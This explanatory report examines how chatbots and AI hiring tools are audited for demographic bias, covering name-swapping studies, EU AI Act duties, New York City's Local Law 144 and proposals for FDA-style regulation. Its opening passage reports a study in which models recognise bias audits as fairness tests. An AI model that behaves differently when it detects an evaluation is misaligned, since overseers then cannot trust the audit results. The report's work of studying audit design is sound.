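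An audit can also fail because the model detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current models to judge applications for jobs and loans and to prioritise emergency patients. When several applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equally. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked applications equally and gave the same explanation when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties do not prove a hidden preference.

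To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the applications as well as the names. Only 2% of the models' explanations then mentioned fairness. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured, or larger.

They also tested whether their method could detect a gap by adding artificial gaps of known size to the emergency rankings. The analysis recovered the larger ones well, measuring a gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but was less reliable for gaps of 0.10 or smaller. Few audits of chatbots include such a check, although it takes little work and would make a finding of "no bias" much more informative.

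Most of these researchers sent questions to the model through a programming interface, with no real user involved. The public chatbot may add hidden instructions, stored memories or web searches. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, compared shopping advice from both and concluded that auditors cannot assume the programming interface's answers represent what consumers see. Real users also ask follow-up questions. A woman who gets a low salary figure may challenge it, and a single-question audit will not show whether the chatbot then corrects itself.

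### When there is no right answer

Comparing a chatbot's answers between groups is easier than checking whether the answers are correct. Kearney and colleagues, for example, measured the models' consistency but not their accuracy, so a chatbot that told everyone with chest pain to stay at home would pass their test.

A chatbot should sometimes give different answers to different users. For example, advice about breast screening should depend on the user's sex and age. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor confirm that the right advice about each symptom was the same for everyone. That makes the comparison fair, but it excludes questions where a chatbot has to use demographic information and might use it badly.

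Error rates need a reference standard, and the four users in the example would each need a different one:

| Question | Possible reference standard | What the company would still not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What salary should I ask for? | Pay for similar jobs in the same city | Whether the employer would have agreed to more |
| Does my employer owe me overtime? | A lawyer's reading of the local law | Facts that the user left out |
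| Do I qualify for this benefit? | The published eligibility rules | Whether the user went on to claim it |
| What is wrong on my X-ray? | A CT scan or later diagnosis | The result, unless the user or a hospital supplies it |

The benefit question is the easiest to audit, because the rules give a definite answer and a tester can invent any number of applicants. Pay data are a poor standard for the salary question, since they may reflect past discrimination. If women in a job earn 10% less than men, a chatbot that gives each user the average for their sex will match the data and reproduce the gap.

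The company could test the chatbot on X-rays with the methods used for imaging devices, running it on stored X-rays from patients with a confirmed diagnosis and comparing sensitivity by sex, age and race, with the sample sizes that the tuberculosis example requires. But it would have to repeat this for mammograms, skin photographs and everything else people upload, and it has declared that it doesn't intend the chatbot for any of these uses.

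### What the EU requires of model developers

Even if no medical device law applies to a chatbot, Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers developers of the general-purpose model behind it. They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must describe methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, where applicable. Authorities can request this documentation, but the public cannot, and Article 53 does not require developers to compare the model's answers across demographic groups.

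Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents. The duties in both articles have applied to new models since August 2025.

Developers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission explains that the code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security to Article 55. Under the safety chapter, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks before release, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the duties after release as light-touch evaluations, post-market monitoring,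 and tracking and reporting incidents. Developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but must set the limits in advance.

This resembles the surveillance of medical devices, but it is aimed at different harms. The Code names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

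Discrimination is not one of the four systemic risks. The Code mentions risks to non-discrimination only among examples that developers should consider when they look for further systemic risks. It requires the company to assess and monitor unequal advice only if the company decides that this is a systemic risk of its model.

The company could plausibly argue for leaving discrimination out. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and less advanced models also give unequal advice. Tonneau and colleagues found racial gaps in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the Act's definition also includes effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and its recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination. A chatbot that gives millions of women lower salary targets than men arguably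 fits that description. The AI Office could settle the matter by saying that it expects developers to include discrimination in their assessments.

Incident reporting is another possible route. Under the Act, a serious incident can be a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the Code gives signatories 15 days to make an initial report of one. But someone has to notice the breach, and a woman who receives a salary target of $140,000 can't know that the chatbot would have given a man $146,000. As with a missed cancer, the harm appears only when someone compares many cases, and neither the Act nor the Code specifically requires the company to do so.

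The Code also expects developers to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release. That could help outside auditors, who currently often pay for each query and cannot test features such as memory. But the access is meant for studying systemic risks, so an auditor of salary advice may not be entitled to it unless the developer has listed discrimination as one of those risks.

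### The position in the United States

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal equivalent of Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI generally leaves out chatbots with no declared medical use. Civil rights law applies to an employer that uses a chatbot to reject applicants, but it much less clearly covers advice the chatbot gives a woman about her own salary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it focuses on catastrophic harm.

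Therefore, no federal rule requires the company to compare its chatbot's advice across groups before or after release. If the company runs a name-swapping test, it can choose the names, questions and grader, and decide whether to publish the result.

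## What device surveillance depends on, and what general-purpose AI lacks

US lawmakers could give chatbot developers duties like those of device makers, such as measuring errors after release and reporting harm. The argument for doing so assumes that certain conditions let people find unequal performance in medical devices, and that general-purpose AI meets the same conditions or has adequate substitutes for them.

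The history of imaging AI suggests that device surveillance depends on six conditions: a declared use, a reference standard, a known population with recorded demographics, a channel from the user back to the maker, a stable version, and an authority that can stop sales. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give an overlapping list for drug approval, which includes a product regulators can identify, harms that tests can measure, and testing regulators can observe.

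### The six conditions

Device surveillance depends on a declared use, which the law requires manufacturers of imaging AI to provide. Makers of general-purpose systems are much less likely to make specific, testable claims, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out.

Imaging also has good reference standards, such as biopsies and CT scans, although hospitals often lack them in everyday care. Chatbot answers have a reference standard only for some questions. For example, published rules determine whether someone qualifies for a benefit, but there is no standard for what salary someone should have asked for.

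A hospital knows who its patients are and nearly always records their sex and age, though it may not record their race. A chatbot's developer may know none of these things about its users.

Users of imaging AI can report incidents to its makers, although MAUDE contains almost no reports on stand-alone radiology software. A chatbot's developer has an advantage because it often runs the model on its own computers and can examine the conversations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) adds that such a developer can usually correct a fault itself. But the developer does not learn what happened to the user afterwards, and if it lets others download the model, it may not see the conversations either.

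The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of hip implant patients because they all received much the same implant. Most imaging software also stays the same until its maker releases an update. General-purpose models change often, and other companies alter them further with instructions, retraining and added tools. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators then have to decide when an altered model counts as a new product, and whether evidence about one version applies to another.

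The FDA can refuse to clear a device and can order a recall, but its power drops significantly once a product is on sale, according to the AI Now Institute. For example, five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%), according to research cited by Carpenter and Ezell. No US agency has a comparable general power to keep a chatbot off the market. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine developers that do not comply.

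| Condition | Imaging AI | General-purpose AI | Proposed substitute | Weakness of the substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared use | Yes | No | Sort real conversations by task, or declare a use at each deployment | Sorting misses rare uses, and a public chatbot has no separate deployer |
| Reference standard | In tests, but often not in everyday care | For some questions | Swap names and compare the answers | Finds unequal answers, not wrong ones |
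| Known population with recorded demographics | Sex and age, but often not race | Rarely | Surveys, donated chat histories, names as signals | Volunteers may differ from other users, and names are weak signals |
| Channel from user to maker | Yes, but with few reports on stand-alone software | For conversations, but not for outcomes | Complaint systems, and incident reports passed up the supply chain | One user cannot see a gap between groups |
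| Stable version | Mostly | Often not | Fixed versions, notice of changes, repeated tests | Needs the developer's cooperation |
| Authority that can stop sales | Yes | In the EU, but not generally in the US | Approval before release | No agreed standard for what a model must prove |

Imaging AI falls short on several of these conditions, including a reference standard in everyday care and complete demographic records, both of which are essential for comparing groups. A regulator that copied device surveillance exactly would therefore reproduce these gaps.

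### Can anyone define an error rate?

The lack of a declared use is the most serious obstacle, because it makes the other conditions harder to meet. An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of chances to make one. To count either, an auditor has to know what the task was, whom the system was meant to serve and what the right answer would have been. A pneumothorax detector's declared use specifies the task and the patients and suggests a suitable reference standard. Since a chatbot has no declared use, a critic could argue that it has no defined error rate to monitor or compare between groups.

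The critic is right that a single overall error rate would be of little use. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of benefit questions and 30% of X-ray questions wrong, no matter who asks them.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of questions about benefits | 90% | 60% |
| Share of questions about X-rays | 10% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 7.5% | 15% |

Group B's overall error rate is twice as high, although the chatbot is equally accurate for both groups on each type of question. Conversely, if the chatbot were worse at reading group A's X-rays, the overall error rate might not show it, because group A rarely asks about X-rays.

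An auditor can still define tasks to monitor after release by looking at what people ask, and the calculation above can then start from an error rate for each task. But covering enough tasks is difficult. When OpenAI researchers sorted ChatGPT users' opening messages, their list of 66 common tasks fitted fewer than a third of the messages.

Regulators can sometimes oversee products that have a wide range of uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that approval before sale can work for medical software with many purposes, if regulators understand how it might cause harm. Drug regulators also know to look for some harms whatever a drug treats. Carpenter and Ezell explain that many drugs put heavy demands on the liver, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure the risk of liver damage.

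An AI regulator could similarly keep a short list of failures to check for in every model. Name-swapping tests would be well suited to these checks because they need neither a declared use nor a reference standard. They could detect a chatbot that gives women lower salary targets, but not a model that gives everybody bad advice or misses more disease on women's X-rays.

A declared use also has a legal function that such a list cannot replace. A company that sells software to find pneumothorax in adults has accepted a standard that its product can fail to meet. A developer that promises nothing specific can respond to any bad result by saying it never intended the chatbot for that task, so someone else has to set the standard.

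### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

The organisation that deploys a general-purpose model could define its purpose. An employer that uses one to rank job applicants, for example, has given it a purpose and knows whom it affects. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach translates best to finished products, which a tester can check for safety and effectiveness. It also wants developers to document the underlying model and its training data, because otherwise nobody could evaluate the products built on that model.

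| | Developer of the model | Deployer, such as an employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it knows | The training data, known failures and changes to the model | The purpose, the people affected and some of the outcomes |
| What it could supply | Documentation, test results and notice of changes | Results by group, and reports of incidents |
| What it often lacks | Demographic data and outcomes | Expertise, money and access to details of the model |

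The FDA has suggested a confidential master file for generative devices, which would let developers give information to a regulator without showing it to competitors. Deployers would also have to send reports back to developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that everyone in the supply chain disclose incidents, including near misses.

Dividing the duties still leaves some with developers. Carpenter and Ezell warn that deployers may be unable to test a model as rigorously as its developer can. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that by the time a problem reaches deployers, it may already have spread widely. Its example is a model that reinforces racial stereotypes, which can result from the training data, from how the developer cleaned them, or from the prompts that users may enter. If the problem comes from the training data, every deployer inherits it and would have to discover it separately.

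Many deployers have too few cases to detect a difference between groups on their own. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women. An auditor would need about 860 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the sample-size formula from the tuberculosis example. An employer with 200 applicants a year, half of them women, would take more than eight years to collect that many. Fifty such employers could do it in about two months by pooling their data, as long as they used the same version of the tool with the same settings. A developer, vendor or registry therefore has to combine the results that deployers supply.

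This division of duties doesn't work for a public chatbot. When a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request, no employer or hospital is between her and the developer. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system, the organisations that acquire it, from the people it is used on. Here the woman is both, and she cannot measure error rates from her own few conversations. The developer is also the deployer, so it would have to take on both sets of duties, without the records a hospital would have.

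### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is a useful test of putting duties on the deployer. It covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen candidates or consider employees for promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, starting in July 2023.

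DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm briefing, lists three duties for employers. They must hire an independent auditor to check their AI hiring tool for bias every year, and post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates in the city about the tool and about their right to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

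The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. For selection, the result is an impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

In the example above, women's impact ratio is 24% / 30% = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. None of the three duties requires an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

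The impact ratio doesn't require a reference standard, since nobody has to know which applicants would have done the job well. But a tool can have a perfect ratio and still make more mistakes about one group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 of each would be good at the job.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected by the tool | 300 | 300 |
| Good candidates among those selected | 280 | 180 |
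| Share of all good candidates selected | 70% | 45% |

The impact ratio is 1, although the tool finds 70% of the good male candidates and only 45% of the good female ones. The employer cannot calculate the last row, because it never learns how rejected candidates would have performed. A hospital registry has a similar problem with cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed.

Few employers have published even this limited measure. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

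Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so these figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke it. According to DLA Piper, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight could conclude that it has no duties under the law. If an employer posts no audit on its website, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, considers its tool exempt or uses no such tool.

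SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that the city narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. It quotes Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, as calling the law "absolutely toothless".

Missing data are another obstacle. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many employers do not record applicants' race and gender, which an auditor needs to calculate the ratios. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, reads the law as requiring employers to account for how their tools treat the "actual population of job seekers". That is the right aim, but a small employer has too few applicants for a precise result, and the applicants in data pooled from many employers may not resemble its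 own.

The city has not made up for these weaknesses through enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department mostly waited for complaints, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that a hotline worker told one test caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

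The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including problems with the data, the methods and the independence of the companies' auditors. Since all 32 companies had published audits, the review could not show what was happening at companies that had published nothing.

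Better call handling would be of limited help, because a rejected applicant does not know how the tool scored other people and so has little reason to complain about a gap between groups. Timko and Schmidt report that the department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better tracking of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

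New York's law gave auditors a declared use to work with but produced few audits, so declaring a use at deployment is not enough. The law places all three duties on employers and employment agencies and none on the tools' developers, so the experience does not show that dividing the duties would fail. A stronger law could cover any tool that scores applicants, make employers register the tools they use, and require vendors to supply pooled results for each version. The city could then find missing audits by checking the register, without waiting for a complaint.

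### Proposals for an FDA-like regulator

Some writers would put an expert agency in charge instead. The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for this in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed a single federal agency with the final say on the safety of algorithms in any kind of product. It would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms for sale only if their makers showed that they were safe and effective for their intended use and took satisfactory steps to prevent harmful misuse. Tutt argues that lawsuits after the fact would be too slow, because algorithms are hard to understand, can do grave damage, and make it difficult to trace who is responsible.

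Tutt draws on the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. Tutt wants an algorithm agency created before a similar disaster.

The argument for acting early is reasonable, but the proposal leaves two problems unsolved for a demographic audit of chatbots. Approval "for their intended use" requires a defined use, which general-purpose chatbots lack. Unequal advice is also harder to notice than poisoned children, and it may never cause a visible crisis. Even in medicine, decades passed between early reports that pulse oximeters were less accurate on dark skin and the FDA's proposal for much larger tests.

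The Ada Lovelace Institute addresses foundation models directly, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It considers the models at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk devices, and more novel. Its plan would require approval for the model and, in high-risk areas, separate approval for each application. Outside auditors would supply some of the evidence. After release, regulators could investigate developers and deployers and compel them to restrict, suspend or retire a harmful model. An ombudsman could take complaints from the public.

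This plan would provide the authority and the reporting channel that general-purpose AI lacks, but what a developer would have to prove is less clear. The institute acknowledges that no best practice is established for developing these models safely, and suggests starting with lighter approval requirements and more transparency while regulators learn. It also says that the FDA covers structural discrimination less well than direct risks to life. Such discrimination may not appear in clinical trials or in the monitoring of a single device, and the FDA judges products against their makers' claims, which may concern only average accuracy. To find unequal performance, an AI regulator would have to explicitly demand results by group.

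The AI Now Institute most wants to borrow the FDA's ability to make companies produce information, though it takes no position on whether to create a new agency. Drug companies study how well their products work because they cannot sell them otherwise, and the institute wants AI developers to provide evidence of benefits as well as risks. It also sees lessons for AI in the FDA's public records of trials and adverse events.

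For foundation models, whose full range of uses is unknown, the institute suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide. It notes that the FDA can search electronic health records for signs that a drug is causing harm, and asks whether AI regulators could use something similar. Many uses of a chatbot have no obvious equivalent to these health records. For example, no common record links advice about pay or benefits to what happened to the person who received it.

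Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, call the whole approach a recipe for "technological stagnation" that threatens American leadership in computing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which supports the approach, concedes that clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford, and suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users. The critics' objection is stronger against approval before release than against measurement afterwards, which need not delay a product. Measurement still costs money, and a small deployer may have neither the staff nor the data for it.

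Carpenter and Ezell are more worried about whether approval would work. A drug regulator can list most of the ways a drug might hurt someone and estimate how likely each one is. Regulators may not be able to imagine some of the harms from the most advanced AI models. Many developers also share little about their models, while US bank regulators have hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter and more than 60,000 examiners. Carpenter and Ezell do not call approval impossible, and they expect better tests and experience with other rules to help.

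These doubts apply less to demographic audits than to catastrophic risks, because an auditor can compare salary advice for men and women without having to imagine an unprecedented disaster. One of the paper's other observations favours approval. Drug companies have a strong incentive to treat the FDA well because their profits depend on getting future drugs approved. Leading AI developers release models far more often than drug companies launch drugs, so a regulator that controlled releases would have frequent chances to ask for missing follow-up data.

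### Proposals for monitoring after deployment

More recent proposals for medical AI focus on what happens after sale. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) recommends inspecting devices whose outputs give objective reasons to doubt their consistency. It cites the FDA's existing power under section 522 to order studies.

Focusing inspections on suspicious devices would save money, but inconsistent performance is a poor signal of demographic gaps, because software that always misses the same fifth of cancers in one group performs consistently. The FDA would need results by group to know which devices to inspect. Section 522 also covers only medical devices, so general-purpose AI would need a new law.

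Babic and colleagues proposed quarterly updates on significant changes. These are better suited to finding gaps because they could include performance by demographic group. A chatbot's developer could send similar updates for a fixed set of tasks. The developer would know when it had changed the model, but might not notice a change in who was using the chatbot or why.

The independent registry that the American College of Radiology proposed in its comments on the Harrison.ai petition would go further. A registry for hiring tools could work similarly, with employers submitting each applicant's result, sex and race, along with the version of the software used. That would solve the problem of small numbers and give the city a list of tools to check. A registry for public chatbots would be much harder to build, because no employer or hospital could submit the outcomes. Users would have to volunteer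 their demographic details and report what happened after they took the chatbot's advice.
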